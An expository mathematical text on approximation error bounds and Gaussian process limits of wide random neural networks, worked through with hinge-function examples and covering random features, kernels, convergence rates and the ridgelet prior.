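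### Lee's bounds for polynomials

Barron's constant requires a Fourier transform. Lee avoids it for polynomials by applying the best density to the Hermite representation and bounding ∫ ‖ψ_z‖ dz from the coefficients. The size of each part f_k of degree k is its Fischer norm ‖f_k‖_F, whose square adds up c²α! over the monomials, where c is the coefficient and α! the product of the factorials of the exponents. For x²/2 it is (1/4)·2 = 1/2. The inputs must have mean zero and be sub-Gaussian with some parameter s², which means that their tails in every direction are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance s². Then some network with N neurons satisfies

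‖f_N − f‖ ≤ (1/√N) Σ C_{d,k} ‖f_k‖_F,

where, for k ≥ 2,

C_{d,k} ≤ s^k √(2k) (2e(d + k − 1)/k)^(k/2).

The bound covers every polynomial, with no further assumption on f, but its constants are large, and Lee expects the bounds to be conservative. It does not apply to inputs on [0,1], because their mean is not zero. For x²/2 with uniform inputs on [−1,1], where Lee lists s² = 1, Lee's exact value of C_{1,2} gives a squared error of at most 37.7/N. Sampling forward hinges with thresholds above 0 and backward hinges with thresholds below 0, using the best density, gives 17/(300N), which is over 600 times smaller.

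A second bound by Lee applies to a ReLU network multiplied by the fixed function e^(−|x|²/2). It also covers targets with infinite Taylor series and finite Fischer norm, and it uses the norm of the whole series instead of the sum over degrees. For s² = 1/d, the constant in front of this norm approaches 2e√(2π), about 13.6, as d grows. Replacing ReLU with the exponential function lowers the constant to about 1.6 for Gaussian inputs, which corresponds to almost 70 times fewer neurons. Most of the ReLU constant thus comes from representing exponentials with ReLUs and from the slack in bounding them.

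### The error at the worst input

An L² bound allows a large error on a small set of inputs. Controlling the largest error is harder because the worst x depends on the draw. Sonoda and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the Gaussian-weighted ridgelet transform, prove a bound that holds uniformly over any compact set K of inputs. For ReLU networks it is

E max |f_N(x) − f(x)| ≤ 8 V R M / √N,

with the maximum over x in K. Here V is the total variation of the signed measure ν, M² is the mean of |w|² + b² for neurons drawn in proportion to the size of ν, and R is the largest value of √(|x|² + 1) on K.

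The proof compares the network with a second, independent sample. Swapping a neuron with its counterpart does not change the distribution of the difference, so the proof can attach a random sign to each pair. Since ReLU never changes faster than its argument, the proof can then replace each neuron's response with its argument w·x + b. This leaves the length of a sum of vectors with random signs, which grows like √N.

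For the uniform hinges on [0,1], V = 1, R = √2 and M² = 4/3, so the bound is 13.1/√N. A direct argument does better. The slope of f_N at s is the share of thresholds below s, and the parabola has slope s. The error at any x is the integral of the difference between these slopes, so it is never larger than

∫₀¹ |share of thresholds below s − s| ds.

The expected difference at s is at most √(s(1 − s)/N), and integrating this over s gives (π/8)/√N, or about 0.39/√N. The general bound is 33 times larger here, so it needs about 1,100 times as many neurons to guarantee the same error. But it applies to every ReLU representation with finite V and M, even when the inputs are functions.

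The same paper shows that the expected largest error still goes to zero when neurons have finite mean size but infinite variance, though it gives no rate. This result covers the hinges with density 2t.

### What "free of the curse of dimension" means

The curse of dimension is that the effort needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Bounds of order 1/√N have the same exponent in every dimension, so authors often describe them as free of the curse, but the constant can still depend on the dimension.

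The constant C_f sometimes grows slowly with the dimension d. For f(x) = e^(−|x|²/2), the amplitude F is the standard Gaussian density, so C_f is the average length of a standard Gaussian vector, which is less than √d. Barron's bound on the unit ball is then at most 4d/N.

In other cases it grows exponentially. Let

f(x) = √2 cos(πx_1) · √2 cos(πx_2) ⋯ √2 cos(πx_d)

for x uniform on the cube [−1,1]^d, so that ‖f‖ = 1 in every dimension. The product equals 2^(d/2) times the average of cos(π(±x_1 ± … ± x_d)) over all choices of signs. If we sample these waves at random, each has squared size 2^d/2, and the exact identity gives an expected squared error of (2^(d−1) − 1)/N. For d = 20 that is about 524,000/N, so a squared error of 0.01 takes over 50 million waves, and each wave in turn takes several neurons.

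The dimension can also enter through the other quantities in a bound. Sonoda and colleagues consider zero-bias ReLU neurons with output weight 1 and Gaussian input weights. The constant in their bound is 8R times the square root of the total variance of the input weights. If the variance is 1 in each of d directions, the constant grows like √d. In infinitely many dimensions, it remains finite only because the variances must have a finite sum.

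Lee's constants behave similarly, with C_{d,k} growing like d^(k/2) for inputs with s² = 1. For the target x_1²/2 with inputs uniform on a 100-dimensional cube, the bound on the squared error is about 128,000/N, although hinges along the first axis still achieve 17/(300N). The Hermite representation draws directions from all 100 dimensions, 99 of which are irrelevant to the target. Lee's framework allows a change of coordinates that removes the irrelevant inputs, but one has to know which they are.

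With s² = 1/d, as for inputs uniform on the unit ball, C_{d,k} stays bounded as d grows. But each coordinate then has a typical size of 1/√d, so x_1²/2 shrinks like 1/d, and the bound on its relative error still grows in proportion to d.

### Choosing the hidden parameters before seeing the target

All the sampling densities so far depend on the target. Random features are instead hidden units drawn from a distribution fixed in advance, as in the finite-width version of the kernel method described earlier. Barron proved in 1993 that such features are much weaker in the worst case. For any n functions chosen in advance, his class contains a target that no linear combination of them can approximate with squared error below order (1/n)^(2/d). With d = 100, halving this bound takes 2^50 times as many functions.

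Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) apply a dimension-counting argument to ReLU neurons in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*. The linear combinations of n features form a space of at most n dimensions. Given M mutually orthogonal functions of norm 1, the squared lengths of their projections onto this space add up to at most n, so their average is at most n/M. If M is much larger than n, most of the functions can't be approximated well, whatever the output weights.

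The orthogonal functions can be sine waves, such as sin(π(x_1 + … + x_5)) on the cube with 100 inputs. There are about 75 million ways to choose five inputs out of 100, and the corresponding waves are mutually orthogonal. If the feature distribution treats all inputs alike, the waves are also equally hard to approximate. The theorem then implies that with fewer than 18.8 million random features, the chance of approximating a given wave to within a quarter of its L² norm is below one half. A network whose directions can be fitted to the target needs only about 30 hinges, evenly spaced along the sum of the five relevant inputs.

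Hsu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of random ReLU features needed to approximate any L-Lipschitz function on the cube (one whose slope never exceeds L) to an L² error of ε. The bound is polynomial in d if L/ε is fixed, and polynomial in L/ε if d is fixed. The feature distribution depends on L, ε and d but not on the target. But the bound can be very large. At L/ε = 2, it grows like d^34. The true power could be much smaller, because the upper and lower bounds match only up to a constant factor in the exponent.

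Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, studied a simple target, a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs. They proved that if a combination of n random features approximates this neuron with a squared error of at most 1/50, then n times the largest output weight must be exponential in the input dimension d. The features can be almost any functions, including deep networks with random weights, as long as their distribution does not depend on the target.

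The proof builds a wave out of about 6d² ReLU neurons. A wave in a random direction has almost no correlation with any fixed function, so features with moderate output weights cannot approximate it. If these features could approximate every ReLU component of the wave well, they could also approximate the wave, so there must be at least one component that they cannot approximate well.

This result bounds the product of width and largest output weight, so it does not exclude a moderate width with enormous weights, although the authors conjecture that the weights do not matter. The target neuron is also very steep, with input weights of length d³, so an error of 1/50 is demanding. If the target has input weights of length 1, the theorem applies only to errors below about 1/(50d³). This is consistent with the upper bound of Hsu and colleagues, which shows that a polynomial number of random features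 is enough to approximate any function with slope at most 1 to a fixed accuracy. The number of features needed becomes exponential when the target is steep or oscillating, or when the required accuracy rises with the dimension.

Sonoda and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper on random weights that if the hidden parameters come from a bounded region, the error for some smooth functions stays above a positive constant however many neurons the network has. But they measure error by integrating over all of space, weighting distant inputs as much as near ones. Hsu and colleagues call this an extremely strong notion of approximation, and it implies little about the error on data in a bounded region.

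### Whether training finds a good draw

As with Barron's theorem, the existence of a good set of neurons does not imply that gradient descent will find it. The lower bounds for random features apply only while the hidden parameters stay at their initial values, so they do not limit training that changes those parameters. Yehudai and Shamir point out that standard gradient methods easily learn a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs, the same target that random features cannot approximate efficiently. Training turns the neuron towards the right direction, whereas a fixed sample is drawn without reference to the target.

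## The central limit theorem and its two Gaussian processes

The bounds above concern the size of a network's error. The central limit theorem also describes the error's distribution, which is approximately a Gaussian process for a wide network of independent neurons. Researchers use "Gaussian process limit" for two different results. One is the limit of the fluctuation under 1/N scaling. The other is Neal's limit for zero-mean output weights, in which the whole function stays random under 1/√N scaling.

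### Deriving both limits

Choose any m inputs x_1, …, x_m and collect the contributions of neuron j at all of them in one vector,

(φ_j(x_1), …, φ_j(x_m)), where φ_j(x) = a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j).

The neurons are independent draws from μ, so these vectors are independent draws from one distribution in m dimensions, with mean (f(x_1), …, f(x_m)). Subtract N times this mean from the sum of the N vectors, and divide by √N. If every entry has finite variance, the multivariate central limit theorem shows that the result converges in distribution to a Gaussian vector with mean zero and the same covariances as the contributions of a single neuron.

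The sum in question is the fluctuation √N (f_N − f) at the m inputs. The argument works for any finite set of inputs, so the fluctuation tends to a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel

k(x, x′) = E[φ(x)φ(x′)] − f(x)f(x′).

Setting x′ = x and averaging over the inputs gives E‖φ‖² − ‖f‖², which is N times the expected squared error found earlier.

Neal's limit needs two more assumptions: the output weight a has mean zero, and it is independent of the hidden parameters. Independence lets the expected value of a product split into a product of expected values. The average function is then E[a] E[σ(w·x + b)] = 0, and the kernel becomes

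k(x, x′) = E[a²] E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b)].

Because f is zero, the fluctuation is √N f_N = (1/√N) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), which is the network itself under 1/√N scaling, so one theorem covers both results. If the output weight depends on the hidden parameters, the average need not be zero and the kernel need not factor.

In both cases, only the draw of neurons is random. The inputs are fixed, and training data play no part. Each draw gives a different function, and the Gaussian process describes how these functions vary. For a network that converges to f, the process gives error bars around f that narrow as N grows, whereas in Neal's limit it serves as a Bayesian prior over functions.

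### A Brownian bridge and a Brownian motion

When the hinges on [0,1] all have output weight 1, the slope of f_N at s is the share of thresholds below s. The number of thresholds below s is binomial, with N trials and success probability s. The difference between the share and s, multiplied by √N, therefore has variance s(1 − s), and its values at two points s ≤ s′ have covariance s(1 − s′). As N grows, this scaled difference converges to a Brownian bridge, a continuous Gaussian process with the same covariance. The bridge is zero at both ends because no threshold lies below 0 and all of them lie below 1.

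Integrating the slope from 0 to x recovers the function, so the fluctuation of the network tends to an integrated Brownian bridge. For x ≤ x′ its kernel is

k(x, x′) = x²x′/2 − x³/6 − x²x′²/4.

The first two terms come from the integral of (x − t)(x′ − t) over thresholds t from 0 to x, and the last is f(x)f(x′). The variance at x is x³/3 − x⁴/4, which equals 1/12 at x = 1. Its average over [0,1] is the 1/30 that appeared in the expected squared error.

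At x = 1, the two four-neuron networks tabulated earlier have fluctuations of 0.175 and −0.25, both within one standard deviation (0.289). The correlation between the fluctuations at x = 0.5 and x = 1 is 0.89, so a network that is too high at one of these inputs is usually too high at the other.

Now return to the hinges with fair random signs under 1/√N scaling. Moving from left to right, the slope of the network goes up or down by 1/√N at each threshold, like a random walk. Its variance at s is s, and its covariance at s ≤ s′ is s. The limit is a Brownian motion, which starts at zero like the bridge but does not have to return there. The network tends to an integrated Brownian motion, with kernel

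k(x, x′) = x²x′/2 − x³/6 for x ≤ x′,

and variance x³/3, which at x = 1 is the 1/3 found earlier.

| x | Standard deviation of the fluctuation, all output weights 1 | Standard deviation of the output, random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| 0.50 | 0.161 | 0.204 |
| 0.75 | 0.248 | 0.375 |
| 1.00 | 0.289 | 0.577 |

The two kernels differ by x²x′²/4, the product of two values of the parabola. Writing ε_j for the sign of neuron j and φ_j for its unsigned hinge, we can split the signed network into

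(1/√N) Σ ε_j (φ_j(x) − f(x)) + f(x) · (1/√N) Σ ε_j.

The first part has the same kernel as the fluctuation. The second is the parabola multiplied by a single random number, which is close to a standard Gaussian for large N. This number measures the surplus of one sign over the other, which is typically about 100 neurons out of 10,000. At x = 1, the second part accounts for three quarters of the variance, and the remaining quarter comes from the positions of the thresholds.

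Both limits require finite variance. The hinges with threshold density 2t and output weight 1/(2t) violate this condition, so their fluctuation has no limit. The variance diverges only logarithmically, however, and an extended form of the central limit theorem still applies. For very large N,

f_N(x) − f(x) ≈ (x/2) √(log N / N) Z,

where Z is one standard Gaussian number shared by all x. The error is thus close to a straight line through the origin. The thresholds nearest to 0 dominate it, and their hinges are almost straight lines on [0,1].

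### The shape of the distribution at finite width

The kernels above are exact for every N, so a network of four neurons has the same covariances as one of four million if we scale both the same way. Width affects only how close the distribution is to Gaussian.

Excess kurtosis, one measure of this resemblance, is the fourth moment of a zero-mean quantity divided by its squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian. For a sum of N independent copies, it is 1/N times the value for one copy. At x = 1, a hinge with a random sign contributes a number that is uniform on [−1, 1], with variance 1/3 and fourth moment 1/5. Its excess kurtosis is 9/5 − 3 = −1.2, so the excess kurtosis of the network is −1.2/N. The negative value means very large outputs are rarer than under a Gaussian. Under 1/√N scaling, no output can exceed √N.

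The same number gives a correction to the Gaussian density. If κ is the excess kurtosis and z the output in standard deviations, the corrected density is the Gaussian one multiplied by

1 + (κ/24)(z⁴ − 6z² + 3).

For four neurons, κ is −0.3 and the formula puts the density at zero 3.75% below the Gaussian value. The exact figure is 3.5%.

*Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes* (Antognini, 2019) derived this correction for networks with symmetrically distributed weights and tested it on 100 million random ReLU networks of 128 units each. The cumulative distribution of their outputs at one input deviated from a Gaussian as predicted. For widths from 8 to 148, the size of the deviation fell as N^(−1.07), close to the predicted 1/N. These networks had uniformly distributed weights and no biases, which gives their outputs an excess kurtosis of about 3.5/N. The tails are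 therefore heavier than Gaussian, unlike those of the hinge network at x = 1.

The correction can also vary a lot between inputs. At input x, a signed hinge is inactive with probability 1 − x, and the excess kurtosis of the network is (1.8/x − 3)/N. This is zero at x = 0.6 but 177/N at x = 0.01. With 100 neurons, there is a 37% chance that no threshold lies below 0.01, in which case the output at x = 0.01 is exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian variable almost never equals zero.

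Random signs speed up convergence because they make the distribution symmetric. When all output weights are 1, a hinge's contribution at x = 0.5 is zero half of the time and positive otherwise, which gives the fluctuation a skewness of about 0.93/√N. The Gaussian approximation to the probability that the fluctuation lies below a given value is then off by at most about 0.062/√N. With random signs, the largest error at the same input is about 0.014/N. For 100 neurons, these errors are 0.6 and 0.014 percentage points.

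### Williams's kernels

Neal established that the limit exists, but using it for prediction requires the integral E[σσ′] over the hidden parameters. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, solved this integral for two types of hidden unit. One type uses the error function as its activation function, a smooth step from −1 to 1 that resembles tanh. Let the bias and input weights together be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and let x̃ = (1, x) be the input with an extra 1 for the bias. Then

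E[σσ′] = (2/π) arcsin( 2x̃ᵀΣx̃′ / √((1 + 2x̃ᵀΣx̃)(1 + 2x̃′ᵀΣx̃′)) ).

Multiplying this expression by E[a²] gives the network's kernel. Far from the origin, and when all input weights have the same variance, the expression is close to 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. It falls from 1 for inputs in the same direction to −1 for opposite inputs, which most of the random steps separate. For one-dimensional inputs and Σ equal to the identity matrix, the outputs at 1 and −1 are uncorrelated, while those at 3 and −3 have a correlation of −0.69.

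Williams's other type of unit responds to the distance from a centre u, with response exp(−|x − u|²/2σ_g²). For Gaussian centres with variance σ_u² in each of d directions,

E[σσ′] = (σ_e/σ_u)^d exp(−|x|²/2σ_m²) exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ_s²) exp(−|x′|²/2σ_m²),

where 1/σ_e² = 2/σ_g² + 1/σ_u², σ_s² = 2σ_g² + σ_g⁴/σ_u² and σ_m² = 2σ_u² + σ_g².

The middle exponential depends only on the distance between the inputs. The outer ones reduce the variance far from the origin, where few units have their centres. When σ_u is much larger than the distances in the data, the outer factors hardly vary and the kernel is nearly proportional to exp(−|x − x′|²/4σ_g²), a common choice in Gaussian process regression. Williams noted that the central limit theorem would no longer apply if σ_u went to infinity and the output weights grew to compensate.

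An explicit kernel makes exact Bayesian prediction possible. Given n observations with Gaussian noise, linear algebra on an n × n matrix gives the posterior distribution at a new input in on the order of n³ operations. For a finite network, the usual method is a long Markov chain simulation over all the weights. Williams concluded that it may be easier to compute with infinite networks than with finite ones.

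The signed hinges make a small example. Suppose we observe, without noise, that the unknown function equals 1/2 at x = 1, as the parabola does. The posterior mean is

(1/2) k(x, 1)/k(1, 1) = 3x²/4 − x³/4.

At x = 0.5 the prediction is 0.156 with a standard deviation of 0.095, and the value of the parabola there is 0.125.

### More than one hidden layer

In a deep network, each layer applies random weights to the outputs of the layer before. Let the weights into each layer have variance C_W divided by the number of units that feed it, and let the biases have variance C_b. If the inputs to one layer's activation functions form a Gaussian process with kernel K_l, the kernel for the next layer is

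K_{l+1}(x, x′) = C_b + C_W E[σ(z)σ(z′)],

where z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and the covariances in K_l. For ReLU without biases, Cho and Saul solved the expectation in 2009. Take two perpendicular inputs of equal length, Gaussian weights and C_W = 2, which keeps the variance constant from layer to layer. The correlation between the two outputs is then 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three. It approaches 1 as the depth increases, so a very deep network of this kind hardly distinguishes the directions of its inputs.

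Proving that the deep limit exists is harder than computing its kernel. Units in the second hidden layer all receive the same first-layer outputs, so at finite width they are not independent and the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply to their sum. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that each layer receives an exact Gaussian process.

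Real networks have layers of comparable width. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets all widths grow together, possibly at different rates. The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that permuting the units of a layer leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The result covers Gaussian weights and any activation function that grows at most linearly, such as ReLU.

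Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, replaced the Gaussian weights with any distribution that has mean zero and finite moments. The proof conditions on the last hidden layer. Once we know that layer's values, the outputs are sums of independent terms and so approximately Gaussian. Their covariance is

C_b + (C_W/n) Σ σ(z_j(x)) σ(z_j(x′)),

where the sum runs over the n units of the last hidden layer. This quantity is itself random, but it is an average over many units. Hanin shows that the dependence between the units is weak enough for a law of large numbers, so the average converges to its expected value and the outputs become Gaussian without any conditioning.

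The shape of the weight distribution affects the limit only in the first layer. Each first-layer unit sums a fixed number of weighted inputs, so non-Gaussian input weights give a non-Gaussian sum and alter the kernel. An output bias with a fixed non-Gaussian distribution would make the limit itself non-Gaussian.

Hanin also corrects the claim in Neal's thesis that two network outputs with separate output weights are independent. At finite width they are uncorrelated but dependent, because they share the hidden layer. For example, in a network of 100 signed hinges with two outputs, both outputs are zero at the input 0.01 if no threshold lies below 0.01. Neal's claim becomes true in the infinite-width limit, where zero covariance implies independence.

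### Rates of convergence

For one input and one output, the distance between the network's output distribution and a Gaussian falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the width. Apollonio, De Canditiis and colleagues prove this in *Normal Approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks*, with explicit constants, for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian weights. Their result covers ReLU and three measures of distance, including the largest error in the cumulative distribution. These are only upper bounds, and Antognini's expansion suggests that the error in the cumulative distribution is of order 1/n, because Gaussian weights are symmetric. For deep networks, an earlier bound that Apollonio and colleagues build on is a sum of terms of order 1/√n_i, one for each hidden layer of width n_i, so it improves little unless the narrowest layer also grows.

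Convergence in distribution of the whole function is a stronger result than convergence at every finite set of inputs, which leaves open what happens between them, such as how large the function's maximum is. Matthews and colleagues restrict their theorem to a countable set of inputs and note that it does not cover continuity or boundedness. Hanin proves convergence for whole continuous functions on any compact set of inputs, but gives no rate.

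*A quantitative functional central limit theorem for shallow neural networks*, by Cammarota, Marinucci and colleagues (2023), supplies rates for one hidden layer with Gaussian weights and inputs on the unit sphere. The rate depends on how smooth the activation function is:

| Activation function | Bound on the distance, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Polynomial or error function | n^(−1/2) |
| tanh | exp(−c √(log n)) |
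| ReLU | (log n)^(−3/4) |

The ReLU bound is very weak. Going from a million neurons to a trillion reduces it by a factor of only 1.7. This is partly due to the proof, which expands the activation function in Hermite polynomials and treats the low and high degrees separately. The bound on the low-degree part grows exponentially with the cutoff, so the cutoff can grow only like log n. ReLU has a kink, so its high-degree coefficients shrink slowly and the part beyond the cutoff is large.

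Cammarota and colleagues compare this logarithmic bound with Klukowski's earlier ReLU bound, n^(−3/(4d−2)), which uses slightly different random weights and a stronger distance. Klukowski's bound is much better when the input has only a few dimensions. For 784-pixel images, its exponent is about −0.001, and the logarithmic bound, which doesn't depend on d, is smaller at realistic widths if the constants are similar. Cammarota and colleagues left open whether any of their rates are optimal.

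Convergence can be fast despite the kink. For hinges on [0,1] with all output weights 1, Komlós, Major and Tusnády proved in 1975 that the thresholds and a Brownian bridge can be constructed together so that the scaled error in the slope differs from the bridge by at most about (log N)/√N. Integrating over [0,1] cannot enlarge this difference, so the fluctuation is at least as close to an integrated bridge.

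In simulations, the width a network needs to behave like its Gaussian process limit has varied. Williams compared finite networks with the equivalent Gaussian process on data with one input and found that the networks usually needed hundreds of hidden units to make similar predictions, though ten were sometimes enough. Matthews and colleagues ran long Markov chain simulations for finite Bayesian networks on six datasets and found close agreement with the Gaussian process on five. These simulations required so much computation that they covered only small networks and datasets.

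### Negligible hidden units

Neal was not entirely satisfied with the Gaussian limit, because each hidden unit's contribution becomes negligible, so no unit can represent a hidden feature that captures something important about the data.

In the signed-hinge example, the data have little effect on any single neuron. Removing one of 10,000 neurons changes the output at x = 1 by at most 0.01, while the standard deviation of that output is 0.577. Observing that the output there is 1/2 raises the probability that a given neuron has a positive sign from 50% to about 50.4%. The 10,000 small shifts together produce the fit. The probability of each sign shifts by an amount of order 1/√N, but the density of each threshold changes by a relative amount below 1/N. In the limit, Bayesian learning adjusts the output weights and leaves the distribution of the hidden parameters unchanged.

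A similar problem arises in networks with several outputs. People often train one network on related tasks, hoping that the tasks will share useful hidden units. In the Gaussian limit, however, the outputs are independent, so data about one task carry no information about another.

Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) state in *Lecture notes* that a network's internal representations do not depend on the training target in this limit, where the width goes to infinity while the number of training examples stays bounded. They recover feature learning by letting both numbers grow in proportion. In some of the theories they cover, the data then change only the overall scale of the kernel, and in others also its shape.

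A fixed kernel can severely limit what a Gaussian process can approximate. The posterior mean after n observations is a linear combination of n functions k(x, x_i), one per training input x_i. If the training inputs do not depend on the target, the dimension argument of Hsu and colleagues applies to these functions too. For their sine waves in five of 100 input variables, any Gaussian process with a kernel chosen in advance captures on average at most 1.3% of a wave's squared norm from a million observations, whereas about 30 well-placed hinges are enough.

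The handicap was less visible on standard image data. Lee and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with fully connected networks trained by gradient methods on MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The Gaussian processes usually predicted better, but the gap narrowed as the networks got wider. The comparison treated classification as regression and left out convolutional networks, which build in the spatial structure of images.

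Neal proposed output weights with such heavy tails that their variance is infinite. A few neurons then keep a noticeable share of the output no matter how wide the network is, and the limit is no longer Gaussian. Under the 1/N scaling, the network can instead learn a feature without relying on any single neuron. Each neuron's share of the average is still only 1/N, but the limiting function depends on the parameter measure μ, which training can shift towards useful hidden parameters. Many neurons can then respond to the same relevant direction.

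## When a neuron's output weight depends on its hidden parameters

Neal's limit assumes that a neuron's output weight a has mean zero and is independent of its hidden parameters w and b. Both assumptions usually hold before training, when a random number generator draws each weight separately, but they generally fail once a network approximates a given function. Below, the neurons are still independent of one another, but a, w and b within a neuron may depend on one another. This dependence can change the Gaussian process's kernel, give the process a nonzero mean, or replace the process with a fixed function.

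### Conditional mean and spread

We can write any output weight with finite variance as

a = m(w, b) + s(w, b) ε.

Here m(w, b) is the conditional mean ā(w, b) from earlier, s(w, b) is the standard deviation of the output weight for the same hidden parameters, and ε is a random number with mean zero and variance one for every (w, b). Only m affects the limiting function under 1/N scaling:

f(x) = E[m(w, b) σ(w·x + b)].

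Both m and s affect the fluctuation. With σ and σ′ short for a hidden unit's responses at x and x′, its kernel is

k(x, x′) = Cov(mσ, mσ′) + E[s² σσ′].

The earlier hinges whose output weights are 0 or 2 with equal probability have m = 1 and s = 1. Their fluctuation at x = 1 has variance 1/12 + 1/3 = 5/12, compared with 1/12 when every output weight is 1, so they need five times as many neurons for the same accuracy at that point.

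The limiting function also has a second form:

f(x) = E[a] E[σ(w·x + b)] + Cov(a, σ(w·x + b)).

The covariance is zero if the output weight a is independent of the hidden parameters. If a has mean zero, only the covariance remains, so the network can converge to a nonzero function only if a depends on the hidden parameters.

### Scrambling the signs

If hinges have thresholds uniform on [0,1], and the output weight is +1 for thresholds below 1/2 and −1 for thresholds above, then m is ±1 and s is zero. The limiting function is x²/2 up to x = 1/2, where it curves upward, and x²/2 − (x − 1/2)² after that, where it curves downward. At x = 1 it equals 1/4, and the variance of one neuron's contribution is 1/3 − 1/16 = 13/48, so a network of 100 neurons has a sampling error of about 0.052 there.

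If each sign is instead an independent fair coin flip, the thresholds are still uniform and the output weights are still +1 or −1 with equal probability, so a histogram of each would look the same as before. But the limiting function is zero everywhere.

| x | Limit, linked signs | Sampling error at N = 100, linked signs | Limit, coin flips | Sampling error at N = 100, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
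| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 | 0.219 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.037 |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.058 |

Under 1/√N scaling, the network with coin flips tends to Neal's zero-mean Gaussian process, with a standard deviation of 0.577 at x = 1. The network with linked signs has nearly the same standard deviation, 0.520, but its mean is √N/4, which is 2.5 for 100 neurons and 25 for 10,000. Because the mean grows without bound, the network has no limit.

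### A link of order 1/√N

The limit is a Gaussian process with a finite nonzero mean if m shrinks as the network grows, with m = h(w, b)/√N for a fixed function h. Under 1/√N scaling, the factors of √N cancel in the mean, which becomes E[hσ], and m drops out of the kernel, leaving E[s²σσ′]. *A brief note on understanding neural networks as Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2021) treats the case where h and s are constant. It uses a sum without the 1/√N factor, with output weights of mean μ/N and variance σ_w²/N, and the limit has mean μ E[σ].

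In the example, suppose each sign agrees with the pattern "plus below 1/2, minus above" with probability 50.5%, and the network has 10,000 neurons. Then m is ±0.01, and the output at x = 1 has mean 1/4 and standard deviation 0.577. A bias of half a percentage point in each neuron's sign noticeably shifts the whole function.

Bayesian learning in Neal's limit produces links of this size. Consider again the signed hinges and the observation that the output at x = 1 is 1/2. The covariance between one neuron's sign and that output is (1 − t)/√N, and the variance of the output is 1/3. For a wide network, the observation therefore gives the sign of a neuron with threshold t a mean of about

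(1 − t)/√N · (1/2)/(1/3) = 3(1 − t)/(2√N).

Averaging the hinges with these weights and multiplying by √N gives

∫₀ˣ (3/2)(1 − t)(x − t) dt = 3x²/4 − x³/4,

which is the posterior mean found earlier from the kernel. With 10,000 neurons, the probability of a positive sign is 50.75% at threshold 0 and 50% at threshold 1. The link accounts for the mean but not for the variance. Independent neurons with these probabilities would still have an output variance of about 1/3 at x = 1, whereas the observation has reduced it to zero. The posterior must therefore also link the neurons to one another.

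### A spread that varies between neurons

Now suppose that m is zero everywhere but s is not constant. The limit under 1/√N scaling is a zero-mean Gaussian process, as in Neal's case, with kernel

k(x, x′) = E[s(w, b)² σσ′].

This is the kernel of a network whose output weights are independent of its hidden parameters, with the hidden parameters drawn from the original distribution reweighted in proportion to s². Although the output weight is uncorrelated with every function of the hidden parameters, its dependence on them can completely change the network's behaviour.

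For example, let half of the hinges have output weight 0 and the other half ±√2 with a random sign. The variance of the output weight is 1, as it is for coin flips. The table compares three ways of choosing which hinges have nonzero weight. The last column gives the posterior mean at x = 0.5 after observing the value 1/2 at x = 1.

| Hinges with nonzero output weight | Variance at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 0.5 |
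|---|---|---|
| Thresholds below 1/2 | 7/12 | 0.179 |
| A random half | 1/3 | 0.156 |
| Thresholds above 1/2 | 1/12 | 0 |

If only thresholds below 1/2 are active, every sampled function is a straight line on [1/2, 1]. If only thresholds above 1/2 are active, every sampled function is zero on [0, 1/2], regardless of the observations.

Different choices of s produce many kernels, but none produces the kernel of a process with smooth sample functions. Such a process has similar second derivatives at nearby inputs. The second derivative of a sum of hinges consists of spikes at the thresholds, and spikes at different thresholds are uncorrelated if the output weights have mean zero and are independent across neurons. Producing a smooth process would require correlated output weights for neurons with nearby thresholds.

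### The ridgelet prior

*The Ridgelet Prior* (Matsubara, Oates and Briol, 2021) correlates output weights with hidden parameters to encode prior knowledge about a function in a network. In Bayesian modelling, people often know roughly what the unknown function looks like, such as a rising trend with a yearly cycle. A Gaussian process can express this directly through its mean and kernel, but it is hard to see which distribution over a network's weights would do the same.

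The ridgelet prior draws the hidden parameters from independent Gaussians, with standard deviation σ_w for the input weights and σ_b for the biases. It then computes the distribution of the output weights from them. The idea is to imagine a function g drawn from the target Gaussian process and to give each neuron the output weight that the ridgelet transform assigns to it for g. With the transform's integral replaced by a sum over D grid points x_i with weights u_i, the output weight of neuron j is

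a_j = Z Σ u_i ψ(w_j·x_i + b_j) g(x_i),

where ψ is the filter and Z is a constant that depends on σ_w and σ_b. This formula is linear in the values of g, which are jointly Gaussian, so the output weights are jointly Gaussian too. Their mean is Ψ times the mean of g at the grid points, and their covariance matrix is ΨKΨᵀ. Here K contains the target kernel at pairs of grid points, and Ψ contains the factors Z u_i ψ(w_j·x_i + b_j). There is no need to draw g itself, and the prior uses no training data.

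Neurons with similar hidden parameters get similar output weights, so this prior makes neurons depend on one another and makes a depend on (w, b). But once g is fixed, each output weight is a deterministic function of the neuron's own hidden parameters. The neurons are then independent draws with s = 0, and m is the approximate ridgelet transform of g. Under 1/N scaling, the network is an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate of g, and it stays random as N grows only because g is random.

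Matsubara and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the hidden parameters, the root-mean-square difference between the network and g at any input in a bounded region is at most a constant times

1/σ_w + σ_w^d(σ_w + 1)/σ_b + σ_b σ_w^d(σ_w + 1)/D^(1/d) + σ_b σ_w^d(σ_w + √(log 1/δ))/√N.

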